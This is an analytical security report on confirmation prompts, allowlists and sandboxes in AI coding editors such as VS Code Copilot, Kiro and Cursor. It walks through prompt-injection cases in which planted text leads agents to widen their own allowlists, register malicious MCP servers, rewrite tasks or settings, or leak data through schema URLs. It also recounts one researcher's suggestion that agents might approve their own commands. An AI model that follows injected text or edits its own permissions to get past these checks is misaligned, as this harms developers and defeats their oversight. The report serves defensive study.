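An alternative to confirmation is to remove a dangerous tool. GitHub had given the tool that installs editor extensions as an example of one that always needed confirmation. In November 2026, Microsoft removed that tool from the older harness. The agent now lists the required extensions for a new project in a file, and the developer reviews and installs them. This is safer than a confirmation prompt, but few tools are so easy to do without. An agent that could not run commands, for example, would be of little use for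 testing code.

Confirmation also lets a vendor treat what happens afterwards as the user's choice. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a flaw in VS Code's built-in browser that Forever Security reported to Microsoft. If a developer opens a malicious project and clicks on a link to one of its files, that file can read other files anywhere on the disk, including access keys. Microsoft declined the report because the developer would already have trusted the folder, and the flaw had no fix as of 29 October 2026. GitHub likewise declined to treat Adversa's finding as a vulnerability, citing the user's choice. Neither company gives this as a reason for adding prompts, but it makes prompts attractive to them.

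### What the case for confirmation leaves open

An editor can be made to stop and ask for confirmation, but keeping that safeguard working takes continual repair. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21518* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records a flaw of severity 8.8 in VS Code before version 1.109.2 that let an attacker bypass a security feature over a network. The company Lutra Security reproduces a similar record from August 2026, *CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, for a flaw of severity 7.1 in the Copilot Chat extension. Neither entry names the bypassed feature, so it may not have been confirmation in either case.

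Microsoft's release notes for version 1.145, reproduced in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), describe a bug in how VS Code restricted MCP servers. Some organisations allow only servers from an approved registry. If VS Code failed to refresh that policy, for example because of a network error, it dropped the restriction until the next successful refresh. It now keeps the last policy it received. Vendors can find and fix bugs like this through ordinary software maintenance.

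A patch can't ensure that people answer a confirmation prompt well. In the notes for version 1.104, Microsoft says that people had been turning on the auto-approval setting "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Some wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically. Microsoft renamed the setting without carrying over anyone's old choice, so everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again, and added a confirmation with what it calls a "deservedly scary-looking warning".

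Gal Weizman of Forever Security is harsher about the prompt that asks users to trust a folder. Weizman told Help Net Security that the prompt gives users "zero protection" because an agent is unusable without trust, so everyone accepts. That is probably too strong, since the prompt gives careful developers a reason to inspect an unfamiliar project first. Microsoft had also just rejected Forever's report because of that prompt. Still, Weizman is right that users have an incentive to accept.

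Developers can more easily judge a request to approve a single action, though how much more easily depends on the action. Almost anyone would find a request to send data to an unknown site suspicious, but a request to edit settings.json may look normal because agents also edit that file for good reasons, such as setting up a project's tests. The developer then has to read the proposed change and know what the setting does.

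### Permission levels in late 2026

VS Code now lets the developer choose one of three permission levels for each Copilot session:

| Level | What runs without human confirmation |
|---|---|
| Manual permissions (default) | Whatever the developer's settings, saved approvals or the harness's own decisions allow |
| Assisted permissions | Tool calls that a reviewer model approves |
| Allow all | Every tool call |

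In 2025, GitHub's researcher expected that better models might eventually allow fewer confirmations. Microsoft moved toward fewer confirmations on 28 October 2026, when it made Assisted permissions generally available in version 1.144. A warning appears the first time a developer selects Assisted permissions or Allow all.

Despite its name, the "Manual permissions" level lets many actions run without a prompt. How many depends partly on what the developer has approved before. The default answer to a prompt for a terminal command or a website is "Allow Once". A developer can also approve the beginning of a command, such as "npm run build", and VS Code will then accept it with any other arguments. Approval for a website covers only that exact host, so permission for example.com does not extend to its subdomains. These approvals can last for one session or indefinitely. An approval for one session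 can still apply when the developer returns to that session, even after closing the window.

A developer can also end up with Allow all by choosing an option that sounds cautious. The window for managing agents has an option to run Copilot in a separate worktree, a second working copy of the project's files. According to VS Code's documentation, worktree sessions always use Allow all. A worktree keeps the agent's edits from colliding with the developer's, but commands run there can still reach the same machine and accounts. A developer who picks a worktree for safety therefore loses the confirmations, though a sandbox, if enabled, makes up for part of the loss.

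For web pages, VS Code developed a more careful procedure that requires two approvals. The developer first approves contacting a site, which prevents the agent from sending data to one the developer doesn't trust. Once the page arrives, the developer approves adding its content to the conversation, which helps keep injected text out. But this procedure exists only in the older harness, which Microsoft calls Local and plans to remove in February 2027. In the Copilot harness, now the default, the built-in tool for fetching pages needs approval only to contact the site, and then passes the page to the model.

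This is a clear step back in principle, since web pages are one of the main ways injected text gets in, but the practical loss may be smaller than it seems. Few people would read a long page of documentation in a dialog before approving it, and those who did could still miss hidden text.

Microsoft does not regard the automatic approval of terminal commands as a security boundary, and it lists specific gaps. VS Code may miss a command inside a longer line. It also reads commands for the zsh and fish shells as if they were written for bash, although the languages differ. A rule that marks a command as not approved makes VS Code ask the user about the command but does not block it.

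Microsoft advises users worried about prompt injection to run the agent's commands in a sandbox or the whole editor in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. The sandbox still works under Allow all, and approving a command does not expand what that command can access inside the sandbox. Sandboxing is still a preview feature on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows.

Isolating an agent does not protect what the developer puts inside the isolated environment. GitHub's researcher recommended Codespaces, a service that runs a project on a separate machine in the cloud, as an easy way to isolate Copilot. *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (The Hacker News, February 2026) reported that Orca Security had found a way to steal an access token from that machine. When a developer opened a codespace from a GitHub issue, Copilot automatically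 received the issue's text as a prompt, so hidden instructions in the issue could make it leak the token. An attacker could then use the token to take over the project's repository.

Microsoft has fixed that flaw. The codespace kept the attacker away from the developer's own computer, but the token was inside the codespace with the agent. VS Code's security guide therefore treats credentials separately from sandboxing, and tells developers to give each session only the permissions its task requires.

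## Kiro: confirmation in one mode but not the other

Kiro is Amazon's code editor, built on the same foundation as VS Code. Like Copilot, Kiro had an agent that could edit the files that held its permissions. AWS fixed this by requiring human confirmation in August 2025, a few weeks before Microsoft did the same for Copilot. However, AWS added the confirmation to only one of Kiro's two modes, and that mode was not the default.

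AWS's *Privacy & Security*, a guide dated 14 July 2025, describes Kiro's two modes at launch. In Autopilot, the agent created, changed and deleted files without stopping for approval. In Supervised mode, it was supposed to propose each change and wait for the developer to confirm it. Autopilot was on by default, and developers could switch modes in the chat panel at any time.

In both modes, Kiro ran nine shell commands without confirmation and asked for approval before running any others. The nine included find, grep and echo. AWS began requiring confirmation for those three in Amazon Q three days after the date on the guide. In Autopilot mode, a developer could therefore let the agent edit files freely and still expect it to ask before running any command outside the nine.

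### Two files that could start a program

Rehberger tested Kiro on 15 July 2025, the day it was released, and told AWS the same day about two ways around that check. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes a demonstration in which the planted instructions were in a comment in a source file, and the developer only had to chat with Kiro about the code.

The first route used the allowlist, which Kiro kept in a settings file inside the project. The entry `*` approved every command. Kiro could write to the file without asking, so it added the asterisk and then opened the calculator. It also turned the editor's colour scheme red, which the same file controlled.

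The second route used another project file, which listed MCP servers. The agent registered a new server whose start command was Rehberger's own code, and Kiro ran that code as soon as it saved the file. This route is more direct because it takes a single edit, while the allowlist route requires the model to follow two instructions, one to change the allowlist and one to run a command.

Rehberger expects that future agents will sometimes do this without an attacker. An agent could read its own documentation, learn how to approve a command, and approve it to finish a task. He gives no example of Kiro doing this.

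### What version 0.1.42 left open

AWS released Kiro 0.1.42 on 1 August 2025. AWS said that the flaw had existed in both modes and that the new version required confirmation for these actions "when configured in Supervised mode".

The flaw in Supervised mode is odd because, according to the launch guide, the agent would wait for confirmation before changing a file. A later edition of the guide, AWS's *Privacy and security*, suggests an explanation. As of May 2026, the agent wrote its changes to disk as it worked in both modes. In Supervised mode, the developer then accepted or rejected them at the end of the agent's turn, and Kiro restored the old files after a rejection. If Kiro already worked this way at launch, the review would have come too late to stop a new MCP server, as it did with Copilot's "keep" and "undo" buttons.

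AWS announced no change for Autopilot users. The agent could still extend its allowlist or register a server without asking. Kiro still asked before running unusual commands, but injected text could get the agent to remove that safeguard. The main defences left were the model's resistance to injection and any isolation the developer had set up outside Kiro, such as a container. AWS told customers to upgrade and to consider which security controls suited them, but it did not advise Autopilot users to switch to Supervised mode, where they would have had the new confirmation.

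An agent seldom needs to change its allowlist or its MCP servers, so confirming those edits would take a developer very little time. AWS may have wanted to keep Autopilot free of interruptions, but that would be a weak reason to skip this confirmation.

The bulletin also lists version 0.1.42 as both the affected version and the fix. AWS probably left out a "less than" sign, since for Amazon Q it listed every version below the repaired one. The entry is partly right as written, because 0.1.42 was still vulnerable in Autopilot. But an administrator could not have used it to find the machines at risk, because the risk also depended on which mode each developer used. AWS issued no CVE for the flaw.

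### Who could plant the instructions

AWS and Rehberger also disagree about who could carry out the attack. AWS says it "requires local system access to inject instructions". Rehberger says a remote attacker only needs to control some data that Kiro processes.

In its account, AWS assumes that an attacker must already have access to the developer's machine to put the instructions there. In the demonstration, the instructions were in a local file, but as with Amazon Q, that file could have come from a stranger's project. AWS may have meant "local" in the sense used in severity scoring, which also covers attacks in which the victim opens a malicious file. That would be defensible, but most customers who read "local system access" will think of an intruder who has already broken in.

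Rehberger assumes that the developer will bring the attacker's text into Kiro during normal work and that the model will obey it. The first assumption is plausible, but the model doesn't always obey, and he gives no success rate. He says uploaded images and tool results could also carry the instructions, though he demonstrated the attack only with a source file.

Later evidence supports Rehberger. In June 2026 AWS said "remote unauthenticated actors" could exploit a closely related Kiro flaw, and by then other researchers had attacked Kiro through a web page.

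### The MCP file again

The attack through a web page used the same kind of file as Rehberger's second route. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes how researchers from the security companies Intezer and Kodem Security hid instructions in a page that looked like ordinary software documentation. Kiro asked for permission to fetch the page, and the developer agreed. The agent then added a server to the MCP settings without asking, and Kiro started it. Every ten seconds, the server sent the researchers the computer's name, the username and the operating system.

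Kiro sometimes displayed a pop-up asking the developer to approve the changed settings. Kiro loaded them regardless of the answer, so the pop-up served only as a notice.

The researchers succeeded within one or two attempts on default settings. However, in the demonstration the developer asked Kiro to fetch the page "and follow the instructions", which gave the model a good reason to obey whatever it found there. Fishbein says a request to summarise documentation could also trigger the attack. This is plausible, but the model might well obey less often.

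The attack worked on versions 0.9.2 and 0.10.16, many releases after 0.1.42. According to The Hacker News' *AWS Kiro Flaw Let a Poisoned Web Page Rewrite Its Config* (2026), the 2025 fix didn't prevent it because the researchers used Autopilot, where Kiro still wrote the file without confirmation.

The settings file in this attack was in the user's home folder, outside the project. In 2025 Rehberger had advised AWS to require approval before the agent wrote any file, and to move sensitive settings such as the allowlist from the project to the user's profile. The 2026 attack shows that moving the settings alone is not enough, because Kiro's agent could also write to the home folder.

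Intezer reported the flaw on 11 February 2026. AWS replied on 3 April that the latest release contained the fix, and the researchers confirmed this in version 0.11.130. AWS again issued no CVE.

### Commands that run when a folder opens

AWS did assign CVEs to two other Kiro flaws that year. Both let a command run when a developer opened a folder, but only one involved the agent.

*When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) describes CVE-2026-10591, a flaw in Kiro. All three work for the security company Cymulate, which reported the flaw on 2 February 2026. Kiro inherited VS Code's project tasks, some of which run automatically when the folder opens. Kiro's agent could write to the tasks file without asking the developer, so injected text could make it add a command that would run the next time the developer opened the project.

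This attack is harder to trace because the command may run days after the conversation that planted it. The command could also run in other editors based on VS Code and reach colleagues who received a copy of the project. Workspace trust gave little protection, since the developer had normally trusted the folder before the agent changed it.

AWS published its bulletin, *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), on 2 June under the number 2026-037. It attributes the flaw to "insufficient access control restrictions in the file write tool" and lists no workaround. The lack of a workaround is a little surprising, because supervised mode, as AWS described it in May, would have shown the developer the edit at the end of the turn, and rejecting it would have restored the file before the task could run. But a developer in a hurry might have accepted the edit, and AWS may not have wanted to rely on that review.

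Cymulate gives the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10. It is hard to see why this flaw received a CVE and the MCP flaw did not. Both let injected text run a command the attacker chose, and the MCP flaw did so within seconds, without the developer having to reopen anything.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-4295, did not need the agent to write anything. Code could run when a user opened a malicious project, according to AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026), published on 17 March. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4295* (2026) adds that the project's files could "bypass workspace trust protections", and rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 and 8.5 under two versions of the scoring system. Neither notice mentions a prompt or a model, so this seems to have been an ordinary editor flaw of the kind Wiz found in Amazon Q.

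AWS advised anyone who could not upgrade to avoid opening untrusted projects, which workspace trust had failed to make safe. The fix was in version 0.8.0, which must have been at least a month old when AWS published the notice, since Intezer had attacked a later version by 11 February.

### Confirmation, restriction or both

Most of AWS's fixes to Kiro began as confirmations, which let a person decide whether an action goes ahead. A restriction, by contrast, blocks the action even if the person would approve it.

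| Flaw | Fixed version | Confirmation added | Restriction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist and MCP files, 2025 | 0.1.42 | In Supervised mode only | None announced |
| CVE-2026-4295 | 0.8.0 | None announced | Probably, through enforcement of workspace trust |
| MCP file, 2026 | 0.11.130 or earlier | In both modes | None at first |
| CVE-2026-10591 | 0.11 | In both modes | None; the user can approve the edit |

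AWS does not describe how it fixed CVE-2026-4295. The flaw was in how Kiro enforced trust, so the fix is most likely code that enforces it properly without asking the user anything new.

In version 0.11, Kiro asks for confirmation before it writes to any path on a protected list, in both Autopilot and Supervised modes. The list AWS published in May 2026 includes the folder with a project's VS Code settings and tasks, Git's internal files, and any file with the name Kiro uses for MCP settings. If the developer declines, the agent skips that edit and continues the task. This confirmation comes before the edit can take effect, unlike the review at the end of a turn.

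AWS also warned in May that Supervised mode is "a code review workflow, not a security control". The warning is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the August 2025 fix, which protected only people who used that mode.

Kiro 1.0 later replaced the old allowlist with permission rules, which are stored outside the repository, according to AWS's *Capability-based permissions*. AWS's *Permissions*, updated on 18 November 2026, says that Kiro always refuses the agent's attempts to write to Kiro's settings folders, both in the project and in the user's home folder, and that no rule or approval can override this. Edits to VS Code's project settings and tasks still need confirmation, and no saved rule can remove that prompt on the developer's own machine.

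This division of the files is reasonable. Developers may want an agent to set up a build task, so it makes sense to ask them. An agent has little legitimate need to change its own permissions, and asking about that would mainly give a tired developer the chance to approve it by mistake.

Kiro also now loads a project's MCP servers only after the user trusts the project. Until then, it asks the user to confirm every shell command, even one that a saved rule allows.

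The list of protected files still needs upkeep. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* reported another flaw. If a user opened a crafted project and sent the agent a message, the project could make Kiro leak data through Powers, which are add-ons that can bring their own MCP servers. By November, the MCP settings of installed Powers were among the files that the agent may never edit.

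Autopilot was still the default in August 2026, according to AWS's *Autopilot*. By November, AWS had renamed it "Accept file changes" in chats that offer a third mode, "Approve for me". In that third mode, a reviewer model judges actions that no rule covers. AWS's *Changelog* dates the new menu to version 1.4.154. Autopilot works as before under its new name, but the name describes more precisely what developers are agreeing to, since Kiro edits most files without confirmation but still requires it before running most commands.

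## Cursor: lists of pre-approved commands

AWS wrote the lists of harmless commands that came with Amazon Q and the first version of Kiro, but Cursor users write their own. According to Cursor's security guide, terminal commands need approval by default, and users can choose a "run mode" that lets trusted commands run without it. In Allowlist mode, commands on the user's list run immediately, and others normally wait for human confirmation.

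The guide is slightly out of date. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, version 3.5 retired the "Ask Every Time" mode on 22 May 2026. A week later, version 3.6 made Auto-review the recommended default. In this mode, a reviewer model evaluates calls that neither the list nor the sandbox covers. A new user who wants to confirm every command now has to choose Allowlist and leave the list empty.

Researchers found three ways to bypass the list in 2025. At that time, Cursor still asked users to confirm every command by default, so these flaws affected only people who had chosen to use a list.

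### The case for a list

An agent runs a few commands repeatedly, such as a project's tests, which it may run after every edit. A developer who has approved the same test command twenty times learns nothing from another prompt. A list of pre-approved commands removes those prompts and leaves prompts only for unusual commands, which are the ones worth reading. Without a list, approval fatigue sets in, and Haugland (2026) writes in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that it gets worse when engineers run several agents at once.

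A list also gives the same command the same answer every time, which a reviewer model may not do. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* advises people who want strict control to stay with Allowlist and approve calls themselves.

Cursor used to offer a denylist as well, which named the commands that needed approval and let everything else run. An attacker could bypass it by writing a command in a way that the list's creator had not foreseen. The security company Backslash found four ways to do this, according to SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor*. Information Security Buzz reported that Cursor was about to drop the denylist, and advised users to switch to an allowlist in the meantime. That was good advice, since with an allowlist Cursor should ask for approval before running a command nobody thought of, as long as it detects the command.

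A list is less certain to make people pay more attention to the remaining prompts. In a forum thread titled *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a Cursor employee defended the push towards Auto-review as safer for people in Allowlist mode who "simply click Run on every command". The employee gave no figures, but if many users do this, a list saves them time without making them more careful.

### Why a command's text is a poor guide

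According to Cursor's *permissions.json reference*, each entry is a command or the beginning of one. The entry `git status` covers only that command, which reports what has changed in a project, while `git` covers everything Git can do, including publishing code and discarding work. In Claude Code, spacing also affects what a rule matches. According to Anthropic, `ls*` matches the unrelated program `lsof`, but `ls *` does not.

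Users often write entries that are too broad. When Cursor introduced version 2.0, it said in *Agent Sandboxing* that some people had listed a whole shell, the program that interprets terminal commands, which in effect approves every command. It added that even "seemingly benign commands like find" gave agents more permissions than desired, as AWS had discovered with Amazon Q.

Narrow entries don't solve the problem either, because the shell rewrites a line before running it. One line can hold several commands, and Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes how that editor splits the line and checks each part. A command can also contain another command, which the shell runs first, putting its output into the outer one. Developers use this for chores such as adding today's date to a file name. The shell also expands shorthand into full words and replaces variable names with their values. The checker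 therefore examines the line before the shell has made these changes. To get every line right, it would have to interpret the text exactly as the user's shell does, and shells differ.

Even a perfect reading of the command line would not reveal what the command does. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the example of a command that runs a script, which may be safe or unsafe depending on the script's contents. Cursor's agent can change most project files without approval, so a developer who pre-approves the command that runs the tests has also approved whatever code the agent writes into those tests.

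Code can also come in through Git, because a repository can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* describes a Cursor flaw, CVE-2026-26268, that let an attacker run code this way. Cursor fixed it in February 2026.

### Nested and expanded commands

The three flaws in Cursor's list came to light within two weeks of each other, but the repairs took until January 2026.

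| Flaw | What the check missed | Earliest date on record | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54131 | Commands nested inside other commands | Published 1 August 2025 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| CVE-2025-62354 | Commands hidden by the shell's shorthand | Reported 29 July 2025 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-22708 | Shell built-ins that change the environment | Reported 11 August 2025 | 2.3 | 7.2 |

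INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) records the first flaw, which let an attacker get an unlisted command past the list by nesting it inside another command, using either of the shell's two standard notations. The attack also required injected text that the model would follow. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.

Version 1.3 had evidently improved the check's handling of nested commands, but it did not cover every way of writing them. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes a flaw in versions from 1.3.4 up to 2.0, which HiddenLayer lists as CVE-2025-62354. The flaw involved brace expansion, a shorthand that the shell turns into several words, for example to name two files that differ only in their endings. Cursor's parser did not expand this shorthand, so it missed a nested command written that way.

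HiddenLayer reported this on 29 July 2025. Cursor was still working on a fix in September, and HiddenLayer's timeline records one on 5 November, more than three months after the report. AWS repaired the find command much faster, but Cursor had to correct how its program parsed a complicated language.

HiddenLayer gives its flaw a severity score of 9.8, while INCIBE lists 6.4 for a flaw that needed almost the same conditions. In both cases, the user must have chosen a list, the agent must read the attacker's text, and the model must follow the instructions in it. A score closer to 6.4 seems right, because 9.8 describes an easy attack over a network that needs nothing from the victim.

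Cursor told HiddenLayer that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary", and recommended its sandbox for macOS. By then it had decided against building a much more detailed allowlist. In version 2.0, sandboxed commands could read most of the disk but write only to the project and a temporary folder, and they had no network access. These restrictions would limit the damage if the checker misread a command.

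At first, however, the sandbox worked only on macOS, for customers on individual paid plans, and with some models. Cursor extended it to Linux and Windows over the next few months. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents stop for approval 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that by February 2026 a third of requests on supported systems used the sandbox.

### Approving a command whose meaning has changed

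The third flaw involved shell built-ins, which are commands the shell runs itself instead of starting another program. Some built-ins set environment variables, and certain variables determine which other program a command will start.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, Cursor ran certain shell built-ins without user approval even though they were not on the list. Injected text could therefore get the agent to change variables that influenced commands the user trusted. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that Cursor also sent each command to a server, which judged whether it was really a program to execute. The server passed these built-ins as safe, so they ran even if the user's list was empty.

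Lisichkin of Pillar Security found some attacks that ran code without any approval and others that needed an ordinary command to trigger them. If that command was on the pre-approved list, Cursor ran it without asking. Otherwise, Cursor asked the developer to approve a routine Git or Python command with nothing wrong in it.

This problem differs from approval fatigue because even a developer who read the confirmation prompt carefully and knew what the command normally does could approve something harmful. The agent had already changed what the command would do on that machine, and human confirmation protects people only as far as the prompt reflects what will happen.

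Symbolic links caused a similar problem with file edits. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes how users of several coding tools approved what looked like an edit to a local settings file while the agent wrote to a system file. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, Cursor showed the link's path but wrote to the link's target when the user clicked Accept. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* describes a slightly different failure, in which Cursor failed to resolve a link's target and wrote the file without approval. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.

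An editor can look up a link's real destination and show it to the user. It is much harder for a confirmation prompt to show everything a command will do, because variables, hooks, scripts and configuration files can all change the result. A prompt that listed them all would be too long to read.

Cursor's fix in version 2.3 was to require approval for any command that its server cannot classify. This goes further than adding one more piece of shell syntax to the check, because it changes what happens when classification fails. But a command would still run if the check misclassified it without detecting a problem, as happened with brace expansion. A developer asked to approve setting a variable also has to realise that it could affect a different command several prompts later.

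Lisichkin thinks users who rely on predictable lists are still at risk, and wants the industry to abandon allowlists and run every command in isolation. Some later evidence supports this view. In September 2026 HiddenLayer reported that the permission check in Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, also ignored changes to environment variables.

Isolation also fails at times. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-50548* records that before version 3.0, an agent could change which folder Cursor's sandbox treated as writable, and so write files outside the project. The sandbox has also become less strict about the network, and by default now lets commands contact GitHub and dozens of other sites that developers need. Lists and sandboxes fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both.

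In Cursor's current Auto-review mode, listed commands run immediately, and only the others go to the sandbox or the reviewer model. Adding a command to the list therefore removes both protections as well as the confirmation prompt. A developer who built up a long list in 2025 and later switched to Auto-review could be less protected than one who never wrote a list. Claude Code's design is more cautious. Anthropic says that when Claude Code's own reviewer mode starts, it drops rules known to let an agent run arbitrary code.

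### Configuration files the agent could create

An attacker could also bypass the command list by avoiding the terminal. NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025) explains that Cursor asked for confirmation before its agent edited an existing dotfile but not before it created a new one. If a project had no MCP configuration file, injected text could make the agent create one that named a command to start as a server. The missing check on new files was a simpler flaw than those in Copilot and Kiro, but it had the same result.

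SecurityWeek reports that Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, found that Cursor saved suggested changes to the MCP file and acted on them before the user could accept or reject them. The two accounts are compatible, since asking before the agent creates the file would prevent both problems. SecurityWeek reports that version 1.3 fixed the flaw, while NVD lists the fixed version as 1.3.9, so the later version is safer to rely on.

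In a related flaw, CVE-2025-54136, a user's approval of an MCP server stayed valid after the server's configuration changed. An attacker could replace the harmless configuration the user had approved with a malicious command, and Cursor gave no warning. The attacker needed write access to a branch the user was working on, or some other way to change files on the user's machine. The risk is therefore narrower than that of prompt injection through a public web page, but it is realistic in a large team.

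Cursor now lets agents edit ordinary project files freely but requires approval for changes to configuration files. Users must also approve each new MCP connection, and each call to its tools unless they have put those tools on a pre-approved list. The rule for files, like Copilot's, depends on knowing which files count as configuration. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-48124* describes a Claude Code configuration file that Cursor overlooked. The file could contain commands to run at the end of an agent's turn, and Cursor also ran them, without asking for approval. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0.

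The allowlist can also come from a project, because Cursor combines the permissions file in the user's home folder with one in the project so that teammates can share rules. Unless an administrator controls the list, a stranger's project can therefore come with its own pre-approved commands. The rule about configuration files offers little protection here, because the agent doesn't have to edit anything. This risk is a good reason to keep permission rules outside the repository, where Kiro moved its own.

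### What Cursor says it guarantees

Cursor describes its run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". That is a fair description of a text matcher, and close to what Microsoft says about automatic approval in VS Code. But someone who lists six commands will reasonably expect Cursor to ask before running a seventh, and few people will read the security guide to learn that it might not. Cursor took that expectation seriously enough to fix all three bypasses.

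The company takes a firmer position on projects that are malicious from the start. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (July 2026), Cursor explained why its bug bounty programme did not cover a flaw involving a planted program file. It said that customers decide which repositories, prompts and tools to bring into Cursor, and it recommended workspace trust for those who work with potentially malicious repositories.

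Cursor ships with workspace trust turned off. Users have to enable it in the settings file unless their organisation enforces it. As in VS Code, restricted mode disables the AI features, and Cursor suggests using a basic text editor for untrusted projects. This is sound advice for reading a stranger's code, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the agent to explain that code.

The responsibility argument would be stronger if workspace trust were on by default, because users would then have to decide whether to trust a project. Now, someone who has never heard of the feature can open a stranger's project without making that decision. In an August update, Cursor did change the behaviour that Mindgard had reported.

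Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reported that Cursor's command-line agent could run a repository's command before asking whether the user trusted the repository. Cursor fixed the bug in three days, then closed the report as "informative" and issued no advisory. Cursor does disclose many of its flaws. The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026) had counted 33 published Cursor advisories in mid-July. But a customer who relied on those advisories would have missed this bug.

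## An audit of AI code editors: actions taken by the editor itself

In the Copilot, Kiro and Cursor cases, injected text often made the agent edit its own configuration, such as its allowlist or list of MCP servers. Ari Marzouk, a senior security researcher at Microsoft according to ReversingLabs, had also found the Copilot settings flaw. He showed that an agent could do similar damage through ordinary editor features that are much older than coding agents.

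Marzouk published the results in December 2025 as "IDEsaster". The name comes from IDE, short for integrated development environment, a code editor with built-in programming tools. The Hacker News reported that he had found more than 30 flaws in about six months, that 24 of them had CVE numbers, and that every AI editor he tested was vulnerable. The products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, JetBrains' agent Junie, and two VS Code extensions, Roo Code and Cline.

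These numbers count the same weakness once for each product that has it, so there were far fewer distinct weaknesses than flaws counted. The Hacker News describes three routes of attack and lists the products open to each, for a total of 14 entries, 10 of which have CVE numbers.

"Every editor tested" needs some care, because Marzouk tested popular products rather than a random sample. Several of them are built on VS Code and inherited its features, so a weakness in VS Code is likely to appear in Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro too. The results for Zed and JetBrains's Junie are more informative because both companies make their own editors. These results show that the problem isn't limited to Microsoft's code.

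### How a permitted edit becomes an attack

The attacks have three steps:

1. Injected text steers the model.
2. The agent uses a tool that needs no human confirmation, often to edit a file in the project.
3. The editor reads the changed file and acts on it, as it would if a person had made the change.

The third step distinguishes Marzouk's audit from most of the earlier research. He told The Hacker News that makers of AI editors "treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years". That assumption was reasonable when people wrote the files, but not once an agent could write them on a stranger's instructions.

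| Route | What the agent writes | What the editor does | Products listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote schema | A data file that refers to an outside web address | Contacts that address | Cursor, Roo Code, Junie, Copilot, Kiro, Claude Code |
| Program setting | A project setting that says where a program is | Starts that program | Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed, Claude Code |
| Workspace file | Settings for a project made up of several folders | Applies settings that can lead it to start a program | Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code |

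### Leaking data through a schema

JSON is a text format that many programs use for configuration. A JSON schema describes what a particular kind of file should contain, so the editor can suggest entries and underline mistakes. According to Microsoft's *Editing JSON with Visual Studio Code*, a file can give the web address of its schema, and VS Code can download the schema from there.

An attacker can use this download to steal data. The agent reads a private file, then writes a JSON file whose schema address points to the attacker's site and contains the stolen text. When the editor requests the schema, it sends the text to the attacker, even if no schema exists. The ping attack on Amazon Q worked in much the same way, but it required the agent to run a command.

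INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025) records that Cursor made such requests without user confirmation before version 0.51.0, and rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. This medium score makes sense because the flaw runs no code and works only after a successful injection, but the consequences could still be serious if the agent can read access keys.

Marzouk reported that the request went out even while the editor was showing the edit for review. As with Copilot's "keep" and "undo" buttons, rejecting the edit would come too late.

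A prompt before risky commands would not help either. In September 2025, Microsoft added a warning to VS Code that appears when the agent tries to fetch something from the internet with common download commands such as curl. The schema request doesn't trigger this warning because it isn't a terminal command.

### Changing which program the editor runs

Editors use other programs for many jobs. For example, VS Code checks PHP code for errors by running PHP from the location specified in a setting. If injected text makes the agent change that setting, the editor can run an attacker's program instead. The agent never asks to run anything, so the developer has no command to approve. According to The Hacker News, the attack didn't require the developer to reopen the project.

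It did depend on the agent being able to edit files without confirmation, but this was the default for files inside the project.

In Copilot, this attack has the same CVE number as the flaw that let the agent turn off its own confirmation prompts, and both start with an edit to the project's settings file. But if Microsoft had only stopped the agent from changing the approval setting, the editor could still have started the wrong program, even with every prompt for a terminal command working correctly.

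### Asking about edits

Confirmation therefore has to cover edits that cause the editor to do something, as well as commands. This is usually done with a list of sensitive files, which Microsoft introduced in VS Code 1.104. Snowflake's *Permission modes* documents a detailed example, in which the agent may edit most files freely but must ask before changing VS Code's settings, Git's internal files, workspace files, or files that control a project's dependencies and build. A rule that covered only dotfiles would miss workspace files, because their names end in ".code-workspace" and need not start with a dot.

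Editor extensions make it harder to keep a list of dangerous settings complete, since each extension can add more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* describes a flaw in Code Runner, an extension with more than 37 million downloads, that lets attackers run code if they persuade a user to change the settings file. OX Security, which found the flaw, had warned the maintainer in the summer of 2025 and considered it unpatched in February 2026. OX's scenario involves deceiving a person, but attackers could presumably get the same result through an agent with permission to edit the file. Protecting the whole settings file is safer than guessing which settings are dangerous.

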